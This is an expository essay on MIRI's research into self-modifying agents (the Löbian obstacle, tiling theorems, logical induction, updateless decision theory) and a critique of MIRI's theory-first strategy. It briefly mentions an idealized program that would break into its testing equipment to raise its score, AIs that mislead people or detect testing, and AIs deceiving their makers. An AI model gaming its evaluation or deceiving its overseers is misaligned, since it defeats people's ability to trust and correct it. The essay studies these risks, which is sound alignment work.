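The paper calls the first agent the parent and its successor the child. In its example, an agent can set two registers, which are places where a computer stores a number. The agent earns $20 if it sets them to numbers with sum 8 and product 12, which are 2 and 6. It loses $1,000 if it sets them to anything else, and gets nothing if it leaves them alone. A guess would be worth making only if the agent were more than 98% sure of it, so it makes sense for the agent to act only on proof.

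Let G be the goal that the registers either hold numbers with the right sum and product or remain untouched. Let T be the system of axioms and rules in which the agents write their proofs. The parent takes an action only if it can prove in T that the action leads to G.

The parent could solve this puzzle itself, but suppose it builds a child with the same rule and lets the child do it. The parent doesn't know which numbers the child will choose. By reading the child's code, it can prove the following:

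*If the child writes x and y, then T proves that x and y achieve G.*

Before it switches the child on, it needs to prove something slightly different:

*If the child writes x and y, then x and y achieve G.*

To get from one to the other, the parent has to infer that the numbers are right from the fact that the child proved they were. People make this inference without noticing it. If a careful mathematician tells us she has proved a theorem in ordinary arithmetic, we conclude that it is true.

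The parent can prove that the child will never act without a proof of safety and will never build a machine that lacks the same restriction. In an online discussion of the paper, one reader suggested that this was enough. But the parent's rule requires a proof about what will happen to the registers, and these facts only concern what the child will have proved.

In such a small case, the child could avoid the problem simply by adding and multiplying the two numbers before writing them, since the parent can prove that the method of addition is correct. The example represents harder goals, where no short calculation can check an action and the child has to reason its way to a conclusion.

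### Löb's theorem

The logician Martin Löb proved the relevant theorem in 1955. Write T ⊢ φ for "T proves φ", and □φ for the statement, inside T, that T proves φ. Then for any theory T that includes basic arithmetic:

If T ⊢ □φ → φ, then T ⊢ φ.

By Löb's theorem, if the theory T proves "if φ is provable in T, then φ is true", then T also proves φ. So T can prove this implication only for statements it can prove anyway, although we might have expected a good theory to prove that all its theorems are true.

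The proof uses a sentence ψ that refers to its own provability, roughly "if this sentence is provable, then φ". Kurt Gödel had shown how to construct such sentences in arithmetic. The argument then goes like this:

1. By construction, T ⊢ ψ ↔ (□ψ → φ).
2. Anyone with a proof of ψ could turn it into a proof of the right-hand side, and T can prove this. So T ⊢ □ψ → □(□ψ → φ).
3. If ψ has a proof, T can check that proof. So T ⊢ □ψ → □□ψ.
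4. Steps 2 and 3 together give T ⊢ □ψ → □φ.
5. We assumed that T ⊢ □φ → φ, so T ⊢ □ψ → φ.
6. By step 1, that is equivalent to ψ, so T ⊢ ψ.
7. T can check the proof we have just found, so T ⊢ □ψ.
8. Steps 5 and 7 give T ⊢ φ.

Suppose T is Peano arithmetic (PA), the standard axioms for the whole numbers, and φ is the false statement 3 + 4 = 8. If PA could prove "if PA proves that 3 + 4 = 8, then 3 + 4 = 8", then by Löb's theorem it would also prove 3 + 4 = 8. A parent that trusted every proof in this way could therefore prove that writing 3 and 4 achieves G, and it would lose $1,000. So if PA is consistent, a parent using PA can't rule out that its child will "prove" 3 + 4 = 8 and act on it. To rule this out, the parent would have to prove that PA is consistent, which Gödel showed PA cannot do.

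Yudkowsky and Herreshoff called this the Löbian obstacle. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) points out that it applies to more than building new machines, because such an agent cannot even affirm that its present reasoning is sound. An agent that never changes its code still has to rely on proofs it will find later. The paper also distinguishes permission for one action from permission to delegate. An agent that delegates has to accept in advance every judgement the second agent might make, which is much harder than accepting a single judgement it can inspect.

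The obstacle also arises outside arithmetic. The proof above needs three properties of □ and a sentence that refers to itself. The properties are that if T proves something, it also proves that the statement is provable (step 7), that T can combine proofs (step 2), and that T can prove that any provable statement is provably provable (step 3). *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that several standard logics of knowledge and belief have the same properties, and that they become inconsistent once an agent can form such self-referential sentences about itself. Game theorists, computer scientists and philosophers use these logics in most of their models of agents. The paper offers two replacements. Any logic that lets agents trust their own conclusions must weaken some part of the argument, so the question is how much useful reasoning is lost as a result.

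### How trust runs out

A parent can approve the child if the parent reasons in a stronger theory than the child does. PA+1 is PA with an added axiom, "if PA proves φ, then φ", for every statement φ. PA+2 extends PA+1 in the same way, with axioms saying that whatever PA+1 proves is true.

Suppose the first agent uses PA+2 and builds a second agent that acts only on proofs in PA+1. The first agent's extra axioms imply that whatever the second agent proves about the registers is true, so the first agent can approve it. The second agent can approve a third that uses PA, for the same reason. The third can set the registers itself, and it could build a machine whose every action it had already checked. But it cannot approve a fourth agent simply because that agent acts on proofs in PA, so approval on this basis ends with the third agent.

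Starting higher gives a longer chain, but the chain is finite even if the first agent starts at infinity. Let PA+ω be the theory that contains PA+n for every finite n. An agent using PA+ω can approve a child that uses PA+n for any finite n, but it has to pick one. If it picks a million, the chain has at most a million steps left. An agent could start at a larger infinite ordinal, such as ω+1 or ω·2 (the ordinals continue counting after all the finite numbers), but this only postpones the choice, because every descending sequence of ordinals ends after finitely many steps.

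A finite chain may not matter in practice. An agent could start at PA+10¹⁰⁰, which takes hardly more space to write down than PA+2. If it had rewritten itself every nanosecond since the Big Bang, it would have used about 4×10²⁶ steps. So the obstacle doesn't realistically limit the number of self-modifications.

But each child's theory is weaker than its parent's, so the child can't prove some of the theorems in the parent's notes. An AI would have to give up part of its mathematics just to rewrite a sorting routine. Participants in the discussion of the draft explained that they did not want a self-modification to force an agent to change the mathematics it believes in or, worse, its goals.

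Yudkowsky and Herreshoff were concerned that the most straightforward description of a coherent self-modifying agent had turned out not to work, even though a human programmer can replace a program with an equally good one without feeling that she has lost anything. They did not claim that the Löbian obstacle would prevent anyone from building a self-improving AI, or that a real AI would resemble their formal agents.

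### Ways around it

According to *Paradoxes of rational agency*, the tiling paper contains two constructions of an endless sequence of agents in which each agent can prove that it is justified in activating the next, and the agents' deductive power never falls below a chosen level. The constructions avoid the obstacle from Löb's theorem because an agent and the one it activates don't use quite the same theory, or don't draw quite the same conclusion from the same proof.

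An endless descent can be built using ZFC, the usual axioms of set theory, which are much stronger than PA. Nearly all mathematicians think that ZFC is consistent, but PA can't prove it. If ZFC were inconsistent, a search through all possible proofs in order would find the first proof of a contradiction at some position k. The nth agent uses the axioms of PA plus the axiom that if such a k exists, k − n levels of consistency above PA remain.

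The nth agent can conclude that the next agent's theory is consistent by considering two cases. If ZFC is consistent, so is the next agent's theory, because ZFC can prove everything in it. If ZFC has a first contradiction at position k, the nth agent has k − n levels left and the next needs only k − n − 1, so the promise covers it. The agents behave as if they were counting down from some enormous number. If ZFC is consistent, there is no such number, so the countdown never ends and none of the promises is false.

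This shows that the parent need not run out of trust. But each theory is still slightly weaker than the one before, though none is weaker than PA. The argument also rests on a fact about set theory that is unrelated to whether the agents are good at their work. And the parent has proved only that the child's theory is consistent, which is enough for some goals but not others. It is enough for goals of the form "this never happens" if a calculation could confirm any violation, because a theory that wrongly proved such a claim would contradict the calculation and so be inconsistent. But a consistent theory can still wrongly prove that something will eventually happen.

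The other bypass is parametric polymorphism, a term borrowed from programming, where it describes code that works the same way for many types of data. Here both agents use exactly the same theory. It consists of PA with an extra symbol κ, which stands for some whole number that the theory never specifies, and this axiom for every statement φ(κ):

if the theory proves φ(κ), and κ > 0, then φ(κ − 1).

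So the conclusion we can draw from a proof is slightly weaker when someone else has found it. Löb's theorem doesn't apply, because this conclusion differs from the statement that the theory proved. We can also show from outside the theory that it is sound whatever number κ stands for. If κ is 0, the axiom is trivially true. If κ is 1, the axiom requires only that the theorems hold when κ is 0, which follows from the previous case. The same reasoning works for each larger number.

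Suppose an agent's goal is to keep two registers correct at every time step. At step t, the agent acts only on a proof that the registers will be correct from t to t + κ. It hands over to a child that will follow the same rule at t + 1, so the child will act only on a proof that the registers stay correct until t + 1 + κ. By the axiom, the parent may replace κ with κ − 1, which gives t + κ, as far as the parent's own rule requires it to look. (If κ is 0, only the present step matters, and the parent can check that directly.) The parent can therefore approve the child, and the child can approve a grandchild in the same way, without any agent's theory getting weaker. Since the proofs hold for every value of κ, the registers stay correct for as long as the agents go on.

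This improves on the descending chain, but someone has to restate the goal using κ, a number with no meaning in the world. The method suits goals that an agent can maintain step by step much better than goals such as "do this at some point", because when κ is 0 the agent can't rely on the child's promises and so can't justify waiting. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff also considered agents in partly unknown environments and gave a crude extension to probabilities, but they left open what rule a self-modifying agent that reasons in probabilities should use.

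*Paradoxes of rational agency* proposes a different change, in which agents act on statements that they may rationally assert, and the formal system can verify its own soundness in that sense. One reader who worked through the logic noticed that the system can build a sentence that means "this sentence is not assertible." The system can prove that anyone who asserted this sentence could also assert a contradiction, but it can't prove that nobody will. The old difficulty seems to remain in this new form, and it matters because an agent about to switch on a successor would not know whether the successor might assert a contradiction.

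### The procrastination paradox

The problems so far come from too little trust, but the tiling paper also includes an example of too much. An agent wants someone to press a button but doesn't care when. At each step it can press the button or leave the job to a successor with the same goal and rule.

Suppose the agent can trust its successor's proofs completely. It knows that the successor will leave the button alone only if it has proved that someone later will press it. The button therefore gets pressed whether or not the successor presses it, so the agent has proved that it can achieve the goal by waiting. Every later agent reasons the same way, and nobody ever presses the button.

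Each agent's confidence rests entirely on the next one's, and no agent in the chain ever acts, even though each step looks reasonable because people delegate tasks like this all the time. A deadline at step 100 would remove the problem. Agent 100 would know that it had no successor and had to press the button, so agent 99 would be right to rely on it. The descending theories above have something like a deadline built in, because trust decreases at each step.

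The paradox therefore shows that a formalism might seem to overcome the Löbian obstacle and still be unsound. Every agent could approve its successor, and the formalism could have no known contradiction, yet the agents could still prove false statements about the real world. Fallenstein and Soares were referring to this problem when they later wrote that the probabilistic system by Christiano and others had run into a related paradox.

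It affects real work on AI. A company might release a model with a known flaw because it expects the next model to help fix it, and then do the same with that model. This is sensible only if someone in the chain has a reason to fix the flaw rather than pass it on, and a general belief that later systems will be trustworthy doesn't give anyone that reason.

### Reflection in a working proof checker

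Fallenstein and Kumar's 2015 work used HOL4, which is based on higher-order logic, in which one can make statements about sets and properties of things as well as about the things themselves. Because of Löb's theorem, they couldn't simply give HOL4 the rule "if HOL4 proves φ, then φ". Instead, they added an assumption about a very large infinite set, which let them construct a model in which anything HOL4's logic proves is true. They then showed how to ensure that φ means the same thing inside the model and outside it, which allows one to conclude φ.

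Like the step from PA to PA+1, assuming that the large set exists adds one level of trust. Fallenstein and Kumar had to assume an infinite hierarchy of these sets to get a version of polymorphism that would suit a system able to replace itself. The computer could check every step of the argument but not the assumptions, which are what the Löbian obstacle concerns. The project did show that an agent could apply reflection to actual statements in a proof checker, instead of to logic worked out by hand.

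### Trust in one's own later beliefs

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff worked with proofs partly because the tools for doing so already existed. Demski recalls in *Seeking Collaborators*, a research agenda from November 2024, that logicians had thoroughly studied how a theory can refer to itself, while probability theory had nothing comparable. An agent that reasoned in probabilities had trouble representing itself at all. Jessica Taylor, Christiano and Fallenstein supplied some of what was missing with reflective oracles, imaginary devices that answer questions about programs that can themselves consult the oracle.

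The researcher Stuart Armstrong had already observed in 2013 that Löb's theorem doesn't hold for probabilistic reasoning. An agent that is 99.9% confident in its successor's conclusions doesn't make the inference that leads to the obstacle. But Armstrong did not offer a theorem about when such an agent will approve a successor.

*Logical Induction* (2016), by Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen, Critch and other MIRI researchers, came closer. It describes a procedure that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and revises them as it calculates. The probabilities work like prices in a betting market. When a statement has a probability of 60%, a trader can pay 60 cents for a ticket that is worth $1 if the statement is true. The procedure must set its prices so that no trader with a reasonably fast strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount.

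This leads to a form of self-trust, in which the procedure comes to rely on its future beliefs without predicting what they will be. Its present price for a statement, restricted to cases in which next year's price will be above 90 cents, must be at least about 90 cents. If it were only 60, a trader could buy tickets today that were valid only in those cases, sell them next year and keep the difference. After enough such trades, the procedure learns to set its prices differently.

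This is the probabilistic counterpart of "the child proved it, so it is true", and the Löbian obstacle does not stop it. But the guarantee holds only approximately and in the long run, with no useful limit on how long that is. The procedure is also far too slow to run on a serious problem. More importantly, the procedure trusts a later stage of the same calculation, while a self-improving AI would have to trust a program with a new design and decide what to do as well as what to believe. A June 2018 post on LessWrong, the forum where much of this work appeared, is titled *Logical Inductor Tiling and Why it's Hard*.

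### Tiling theorems for updateless agents

More recent work is based on expected utility rather than proof, and concerns whether an agent would want to change its successor rather than whether it can approve it. Demski says in *Seeking Collaborators* that a set of properties tiles if no self-modification will change them when both predecessor and successor have them. He thinks this is a severe test for a decision theory and eliminates many that otherwise look good.

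The counterfactual mugging example shows why. A being that can predict people perfectly tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, the being asks you for $10. If it lands tails, the being gives you $100, but only if you would have paid after heads. Before the toss, being someone who would pay is worth ½ × $100 − ½ × $10 = $45 on average. But after the coin lands heads, paying only loses you $10, so under both of the most popular decision theories you should refuse. An AI that followed either theory would therefore want to rewrite itself before the toss so that it would pay, which means that its way of making decisions does not tile.

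Wei Dai's updateless decision theory (UDT) tells an agent to choose the action it would have wanted to commit to beforehand. A UDT agent pays the $10 without needing to rewrite itself first. This suggests that UDT should tile, but in August 2024 *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* still reported no theorem proving this. In March 2025, Demski, Norman Hsia and Paul Rapoport gave some theorems, which they call mathematical sketches.

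Demski and his co-authors start by comparing a robot that changes itself with one that only pretends to. The first rewires its own circuits with a soldering iron. The second goes through the same motions without changing anything, and afterwards behaves exactly as the rewired robot would. They assume that the world is "fair", meaning that an agent's success depends only on how it behaves and not on how it works inside. Both robots then do equally well, so rewiring has no advantage over pretending.

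The theorem follows almost immediately for a version of UDT called UDT 1.1. An agent using it chooses a complete policy, which specifies what it will do in every situation it might face. For any policy that includes self-modification, an equally good policy produces the same outward behaviour without it, so the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself.

Demski and his co-authors were not satisfied with this, because an agent that works out its whole policy in a single calculation can foresee every decision its later self will make, which violates the Vingean principle. They turned to UDT 1.0, which decides what to do in each situation separately and is uncertain about what it will do in the others.

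UDT 1.0 has a problem of its own. Suppose an agent must press a red or green button on each of two occasions. It knows which occasion it is facing, but it forgets the first choice before it makes the second. It gets $10 if it presses green both times, $5 if it presses red both times, and otherwise nothing. If the agent thinks there is a probability q that it chooses green on the other occasion, it expects 10q dollars from pressing green and 5(1 − q) dollars from pressing red. So it presses red if q is below one third, and it may do so both times and get $5 instead of $10. Such an agent would have a good reason to turn itself into UDT 1.1.

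One theorem deals with this by assuming that the agent never faces a coordination problem of this kind. Demski and his co-authors acknowledge that this assumes too much, because the agent trusts itself only because we have assumed that its decisions are good. Another theorem uses more detailed assumptions. One is that every self-modification changes what the agent does in exactly one situation and can't cause another self-modification. A second, called "faith in joint argmax", is roughly that the agent expects its choice in the other situation, whatever it turns out to be, to do at least as well as any choice it could name now.

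That is quite close to how Deep Blue's programmers thought about its moves, and it seems the right kind of belief for one agent to have about another. But the other conditions are far from what MIRI originally worried about. An AI in a hard takeoff might replace its whole design at once, whereas the agent in the theorem changes one response at a time. The world may also be unfair in the relevant sense. If other AIs can read an agent's code and will cooperate only with code they can understand, the agent may benefit from changing its code even though its behaviour stays the same.

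Also, the theorem shows only that the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself. If the agent values a self-modification and its imitation equally, it could still choose the self-modification unless someone added a rule for ties.

Demski has since written about a drawback of UDT itself. In *Coherent Care*, he admits that a UDT agent needs a prior, a set of probabilities it holds before it has seen anything, and that it isn't clear what this prior should be in real life. For instance, we would have to decide which mathematical truths the prior already contains. He considers the drawback especially serious for trust between people and AIs, who may not divide up the world into the same concepts.

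### Tiling without knowing everything

The agent in the 2025 theorems is also logically omniscient, meaning it knows every logical consequence of its beliefs. A real agent makes mistakes when estimating how good an action is. *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, a follow-up available by June 2026, examines what happens to the theorem if the agent makes such mistakes but learns from experience, using methods related to logical induction.

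The errors in the proof's several steps add up in the conclusion, but none is amplified along the way. If utilities range from 0 to 1 and three steps have errors of 0.02, 0.01 and 0.01, the agent might prefer modifying itself to staying the same by up to 0.04. As the agent learns, the average error over all its decisions tends to zero, and so does its average preference for changing itself.

The proof assumes that the agent's action in one situation gives it no information about its action in another. Two alternatives can replace this assumption. The agent can accept a guarantee that covers only some kinds of situation, which may exclude the best one. Or it can commit to exploring, by repeatedly trying every combination of ordinary actions, but less and less often. With exploration, the agent needs no special assumptions about how its choices are related. It also never has to try an irreversible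 self-modification, since it can learn the value of one by imitating it.

These conditions fit poorly with an argument about a single attempt. An agent that tries every ordinary action will also try the disastrous ones. The agent can also keep making mistakes forever and still have a long-run average of zero. If it makes one at step 1, one at step 10, one at step 100 and so on, it has made seven after a million steps, and the average is tiny. That would be excellent for a program that sets prices in a shop, but we learn very little from the average if any of the seven mistakes could make people lose control of the AI.

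The new theorem also keeps the restriction to one change at a time, and it assumes that parent and child share a single set of probabilities. If the child learns separately, its estimates may differ from the parent's, and the proof no longer applies. *Tiling Without Omniscience* lists this as an open question. The gap is large because an intelligence explosion would mainly produce successors with better ways of learning than their parents had.

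### Keeping the top level fixed

One could also try to avoid the problem by restricting which parts of its source code the AI may rewrite, a possibility that *Paradoxes of rational agency* mentions. The agent could keep the same proof checker and the same rule for action forever, and improve everything else. It would then never have to prove a new checker sound. Its makers would have vouched for the original checker from outside, just as we trust PA without a proof in PA.

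A commenter on the later tiling work made a similar suggestion. The commenter thought that the Löbian obstacle mattered for an AI that would improve itself all the way to superintelligence, but that it made the research much harder. A "fixed meta level" might be enough for a less ambitious system, just powerful enough to carry out a limited task that makes the world safer. The levels below it could still become very capable, and it might be easier to argue that the whole system would keep its desirable properties.

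This is a good objection, and it fits with Yudkowsky's view that only some parts of an AI need very strict treatment. It also doesn't require anyone to physically prevent the AI from changing the top level. In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016), Everitt, Filan, Daswani and Hutter studied agents that can replace their own policy at every step. They proved that an agent can be designed to refrain from all such changes even though it could make them. The agent has to consider how a modification would alter its later actions, and judge the results by its present goals. But their agent works out the value of its future policies directly, so the proof doesn't cover a successor that the agent can't predict.

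A fixed top level has other drawbacks. The AI can't replace a checker that is too slow or whose axioms are too weak, and it can't correct a mistake its makers made in the rule for action. A fixed top level also helps little when the AI builds a separate machine. A probe on Mars can't consult Earth before every action, because the round trip for a signal can take up to forty minutes. The AI must either give the probe a fixed list of permitted actions or trust it to judge for itself, which means approving another agent's reasoning in advance.

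## Whether one attempt implies theory before experiments

The agents in the tiling research are mathematical models that nobody expects to build. The sixth step of MIRI's argument is that researchers should study them anyway, because people will have only one attempt at aligning powerful AI and tests on weaker systems will not teach them enough. Someone could accept both reasons and still choose other work, such as persuading governments to delay powerful AI or studying the internals of systems that companies are already training.

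### What else the step needs

To get from one attempt to mathematics, the argument needs at least three more premises:

- The theory that researchers develop now will apply to the AI that people eventually build.
- The theory will be ready before that AI is.
- No experiment that researchers can do now would teach them more.

Having only one attempt doesn't support any of these. It makes failure worse, so every kind of preparation becomes more valuable, including experiments. A student who can take an exam only once has good reason to study hard, but that doesn't mean the textbook will help more than past exam papers.

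MIRI's researchers knew that their theory might not apply. Soares and Fallenstein argued in 2014 that all work done in advance carries this risk, and that starting early was wiser than trying to produce the relevant theory at the last minute. That is a good argument against waiting, but it doesn't help with the choice between theory and experiments, since researchers could have started either one in 2014.

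Soares addressed experiments when a reader of the agenda objected that safety and capability would have to develop together. The reader had found even a primitive prototype immensely valuable for thinking about safety. Soares agreed that a prototype of a generally intelligent system would be very useful, but said that nobody had one, and that existing systems were too far from general intelligence for practical work on them to have a high chance of being relevant later. A 2017 Future of Life Institute article about Fallenstein's work gives a similar reason for studying formal foundations: nobody knew how a superintelligent system would be designed.

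This view was reasonable in 2014, but it is much harder to defend now that researchers can experiment on AIs that write software, mislead people and notice when they are being tested. Researchers may still learn too little from those experiments, but they now have relevant systems to study.

### How MIRI chose its problems

In *MIRI's Approach* (MIRI, 2015), Soares explained that MIRI looked for problems that people could not solve even if the task were far simpler. As an example, he imagined a computer the size of Jupiter, connected to the internet and some robotic factories. He argued that nobody would know how to program it to make as much diamond as possible.

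People do know how a computer with unlimited power could learn to score well on almost any test. It would consider every possible explanation of how the test produces its scores and discard those that conflict with what it has seen. It would then choose the actions with the highest predicted scores under the remaining explanations, giving more weight to simpler explanations. But the program uses only each explanation's predictions and doesn't examine how the explanation produces them. If the program can break into the testing equipment, the plan with the highest predicted score is probably to do that and change the score.

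To make diamond, the program would have to find the carbon atoms in its model of the world and count those bonded to four others. It would also have to keep the same goal after learning that atoms consist of protons, neutrons and electrons. Soares thought that if nobody could describe such a program even with unlimited computing power, some basic concept was missing. He expected the missing concepts to be useful whatever kind of AI people eventually built, which he admitted was the controversial part of his argument.

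MIRI then dropped problems from the list if ordinary AI research would probably solve them anyway, if people could safely leave them to a later AI, or if nobody could yet do productive mathematical research on them.

Soares and Fallenstein used probability to illustrate what people can delegate to an AI. Someone who understands Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given evidence, can ask an AI to find faster ways to approximate it. Without that understanding, they can only ask for "good ways to update probabilities", and can't tell whether the AI has answered the right question. What people can delegate also depends on the AI's motives. An AI with almost any goal has reason to improve its own vision, so its makers can let it do so. But they can hardly ask an AI with a reason to deceive them to design an AI that accepts correction.

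MIRI treats the intelligence explosion as a reason alignment work is urgent, but also as a reason people have fewer problems to solve themselves. Soares and Fallenstein cite Good and Bostrom for the idea that machines will do much of the work of improving machines. They conclude that people need to solve only the parts of the problem they couldn't trust a machine to solve.

The tractability requirement does little to support the case for theory, because Soares defined a tractable problem as one on which people can do productive mathematical research today. An important problem that needed experiments would fail by definition. The criteria can therefore help mathematicians choose among mathematical problems, but they can't show that mathematics is what they should be doing.

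A better reason for MIRI's approach is that other groups neglected it. A small group can do a lot of good by working on something others ignore, even if the field should put most of its effort elsewhere. A comment on *Daniel Dewey on MIRI's Highly Reliable Agent Design Work* quotes this defence, that MIRI's research was useful because it relied on a combination of assumptions no other group was exploring. This argument justifies having one group like MIRI, but it would weaken if most safety researchers followed MIRI's example.

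### What the chess analogy shows

Soares argues that theory has to come first mainly by comparison with chess, where Shannon's description of perfect play cleared up Poe's confusion and gave later programmers something to approximate. He added that DeepMind's founders reasoned similarly when they counted the completion of Shane Legg's thesis, which described an ideal learning agent that no real computer could run, as one of four signs that it was time to start the company.

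The comparison shows that a solution nobody can run may still be useful. But someone with Poe's understanding of chess could not have built a strong chess machine, so there was no danger of building one before the theory existed. Modern developers can train a very capable network without understanding how it works. Soares and Fallenstein foresaw this, and wrote that poorly understood methods might be enough to produce superintelligence but would be unlikely to produce an aligned one. They may be right, but nobody had to align a chess program, so the history of chess is not evidence for their claim.

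The analogy also doesn't show how much of a future AI the theory would describe. AlphaGo, the program that beat a champion at Go in 2016, searched through possible moves much as Shannon had proposed. But it used neural networks to suggest moves and evaluate positions, and Shannon's theory doesn't explain how those networks produced their outputs. If most of an AI's thinking happens in its learned parts, a theory of the ideal agent may help its makers define what they want the AI to do but not check whether it is doing it.

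Soares noted that 46 years passed between Shannon's paper and Deep Blue. Much of that time was spent waiting for faster computers, so alignment theory might not take as long to apply. Still, such a long gap between theory and application is an awkward example for people who were worried about running out of time.

One reader of the agenda suggested bridges and aeroplanes as better comparisons. Engineers knew the basic laws of physics but still had to experiment, because materials and air flows behaved in ways too complicated to predict from those laws. Soares agreed that practical work is necessary both before the theory, to find the right questions, and after it. They disagreed about whether the AI of 2014 was good enough to use in the early experiments. Another defender of MIRI's approach said that Shannon needed to know about chess but not about the programming tools of 1950, and that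 modern AI was more like the tools. This guess now looks wrong, because companies build their most capable systems with deep learning.

In some of MIRI's own historical examples, experiments also came before theory. Soares later praised the physicist James Clerk Maxwell for expressing in a few equations what Michael Faraday had understood about electricity and magnetism only by intuition. But Faraday had gained that intuition in the laboratory, and Maxwell worked from hundreds of pages of Faraday's notes. The example shows why theory matters, but it gives little reason to postpone experiments.

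### Did the hard-takeoff argument lead to the research?

MIRI's research on how a system can reason about itself was under way by November 2012, more than a year before Bostrom's *Superintelligence* came out, so MIRI did not choose its research in response to the book. Soares and Fallenstein cite the book throughout their 2014 agenda, for the definition of superintelligence, the danger that an AI will deceive its makers and the intelligence explosion, but they were using it to explain a programme that already existed.

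The reasoning is much older than the book, however. Yudkowsky had hoped since at least 2005 that a self-improving AI would prove its changes correct, and he argued publicly for a hard takeoff in 2008. This order of events fits the usual account, that fear of a hard takeoff led MIRI to mathematics, but it also fits more ordinary explanations. Open Philanthropy dates MIRI's move to full-time technical research to 2013, after years of mainly writing for the public and helping to run the Singularity Summit. MIRI had just sold the summit, which may explain the timing better than any change in its beliefs about AI.

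Even people close to MIRI found its motives hard to understand. At the start of MIRI's 2013 strategy conversation, Karnofsky admitted that he and his friends often called its strategy bad, then told Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser, "I don't really know what you guys are doing or why." Nearly a decade later, Rice and Manheim (2022) were still sorting out the different arguments for this kind of work in *Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs as a Useful Path to Artificial Intelligence Safety*. Some supporters hope for a precise theory that engineers can use to build an AI. Others want only to become less confused, so that they can recognise a dangerous design when they see one. The first aim needs a much more complete theory than the second, because a partial explanation may be enough to notice a mistake but not to build an AI.

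We can partly separate the motives by asking what MIRI would have done if it had expected a slow takeoff. Soares wrote in 2015 that MIRI made no strong claims about exactly how quickly AI would become superintelligent, and he and Fallenstein thought their topics would be useful whether such systems were ten years away or a hundred. So MIRI could have studied decision theory and uncertainty about mathematics without believing in a hard takeoff. The work on trusting a long line of successors depends more on a hard takeoff, since people would need that trust less if they had a year to examine each successor.

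Skill and taste also influenced MIRI's choice of theory. MIRI hired people for their ability in mathematics and computer science, and Soares later wrote that most of its staff shared a taste for getting the foundations of a subject right. He also said that for years the only way MIRI knew to speed up its research was to add an unusual kind of mathematician. A group like that would probably have found mathematical problems to work on whatever it believed about takeoff speed. This is a reason to check whether MIRI's arguments would have persuaded a group of experimenters, though it doesn't make those arguments wrong.

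### What the reviewers thought

In 2016 Open Philanthropy reviewed five results that MIRI considered among its best from the previous 18 months. All five belonged to "highly reliable agent design", MIRI's name for the part of its agenda about how an ideal agent should reason and make decisions. Open Philanthropy's technical advisers were Christiano, Steinhardt, Amodei and Christopher Olah, who is known for studying the internal workings of neural networks. It also commissioned reviews from seven computer science professors and one graduate student.

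The reviewers thought the work took technical skill but was mostly unimpressive. The main exception was Fallenstein and Kumar's project with the HOL4 proof checker, which its outside reviewer thought relatively few computer scientists could have done. Open Philanthropy compared the five results combined to what an intelligent graduate student might produce unsupervised in one to three years. It recommended a grant of $500,000, after considering $1.5 million a year for two years.

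MIRI had predicted that, whether or not its work had made substantial progress, the reviewers would probably be unimpressed unless they had much more time to discuss it. If MIRI was right, the poor reviews are only weak evidence that the work had made little progress. Suppose reviewers would be unimpressed 95% of the time by research that had made little progress, and 80% of the time by research that had made a lot. Someone who thought the two equally likely should, after a poor review, lower the chance of substantial progress from 50% only to about 46%. But the same reasoning means that MIRI could offer outsiders very little evidence that its work was going well.

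The advisers also doubted that solving MIRI's problems was crucial for safety, a criticism that doesn't depend on how impressive they found the mathematics. They strongly agreed that the work was especially unlikely to help if deep learning led to transformative AI within 20 years. Half of that time has passed, and the leading AI systems all use deep learning.

Christiano had thought about these questions longer than the other advisers, and he tended to be the most optimistic about MIRI's work. Open Philanthropy suggested he might understand the alignment problem better. He had also worked with MIRI, while Steinhardt and Amodei had been arguing with it since at least 2013, so the advisers' views were partly formed already.

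In 2017 Daniel Dewey, a programme officer at Open Philanthropy, published an assessment of the agenda after spending about 100 hours trying to understand it. He accepted much of MIRI's case, including that people might be unable to intervene once some advanced AIs were running, and that they should be very worried if nobody could describe what such an AI was doing in a way that justified confidence. He disagreed with MIRI about whether its kind of theory would provide such a description.

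His main reason was that he could not find a case where researchers had used a complete mathematical description of an ideal reasoner to predict, explain or fix a problem in a real AI system. AIXI, Hutter's ideal agent, had existed for years, but the most he had heard was that two accomplished researchers found it a useful source of inspiration. He also thought training an AI to reason in ways people approve of looked more promising. This approach fit the methods companies were already using, and it didn't require researchers to notice and solve every important problem of reasoning in advance.

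Dewey gave about a 20% chance that highly reliable agent design would significantly help people build aligned AI if the research matured and little other alignment research was done. Taking other research into account, he lowered this to about 10%. Both figures are conditional on the research maturing, so if it had a one in four chance of doing so in time, the overall chance of significant help would be about 2.5%. Dewey still wanted MIRI to continue at roughly its existing size, because few others would do the work and he respected its researchers' judgement.

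He was also cautious about treating other experts' lack of interest as evidence against MIRI's work. He believed MIRI's work on decision theory was a significant advance in philosophy, yet few professional philosophers had taken it up. So experts could overlook good work by MIRI, although he doubted that this fully explained AI researchers' reaction.

Soares replied that by useful theory he meant something like Bayes' rule. Nobody builds a perfect Bayesian reasoner, but the rule helps engineers see why a practical method works and when it will fail. He compared the mistakes he feared to the decision by the designers of the C programming language, in the early 1970s, to mark the end of a piece of text with a special character instead of storing its length. The choice looked small, but it was still causing security flaws decades later.

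He also said that a powerful AI's code would not have to be free of errors or proven safe. If a design had a serious flaw, he thought the AI would most likely not work, though it might also be misaligned in a way that its developers could easily see but not fix. This differs considerably from the idea that almost any mistake kills everyone. On this account, a careful team's most likely failure is to get stuck, and theory is valuable because it might help the team make progress again before a less careful one catches up.

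This answers part of Dewey's objection, since a theory can be useful without describing a real AI completely. But Soares's best examples come from subjects where the theory is already finished and its uses are clear. In the same year, Open Philanthropy renewed its support with a much larger grant of $3.75 million over three years (*Machine Intelligence Research Institute General Support 2017*, 2017).

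### Accepting changes by proof or by test

Self-modifying programs are a good case for comparing theory and experiment directly, because researchers have proposed both proofs and tests for deciding which changes to accept.

The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber described the Gödel machine in 2003. One part of this program works on a task while another searches for a proof that some change to the program's code would help it achieve its goal better than continuing to search. When it finds such a proof, it makes the change, which may affect any part of the program, including the proof search. If its axioms are true, every change is an improvement as measured by its goal. But someone has to supply axioms that correctly describe the computer and the relevant parts of the world, and useful proofs may be far too hard to find.

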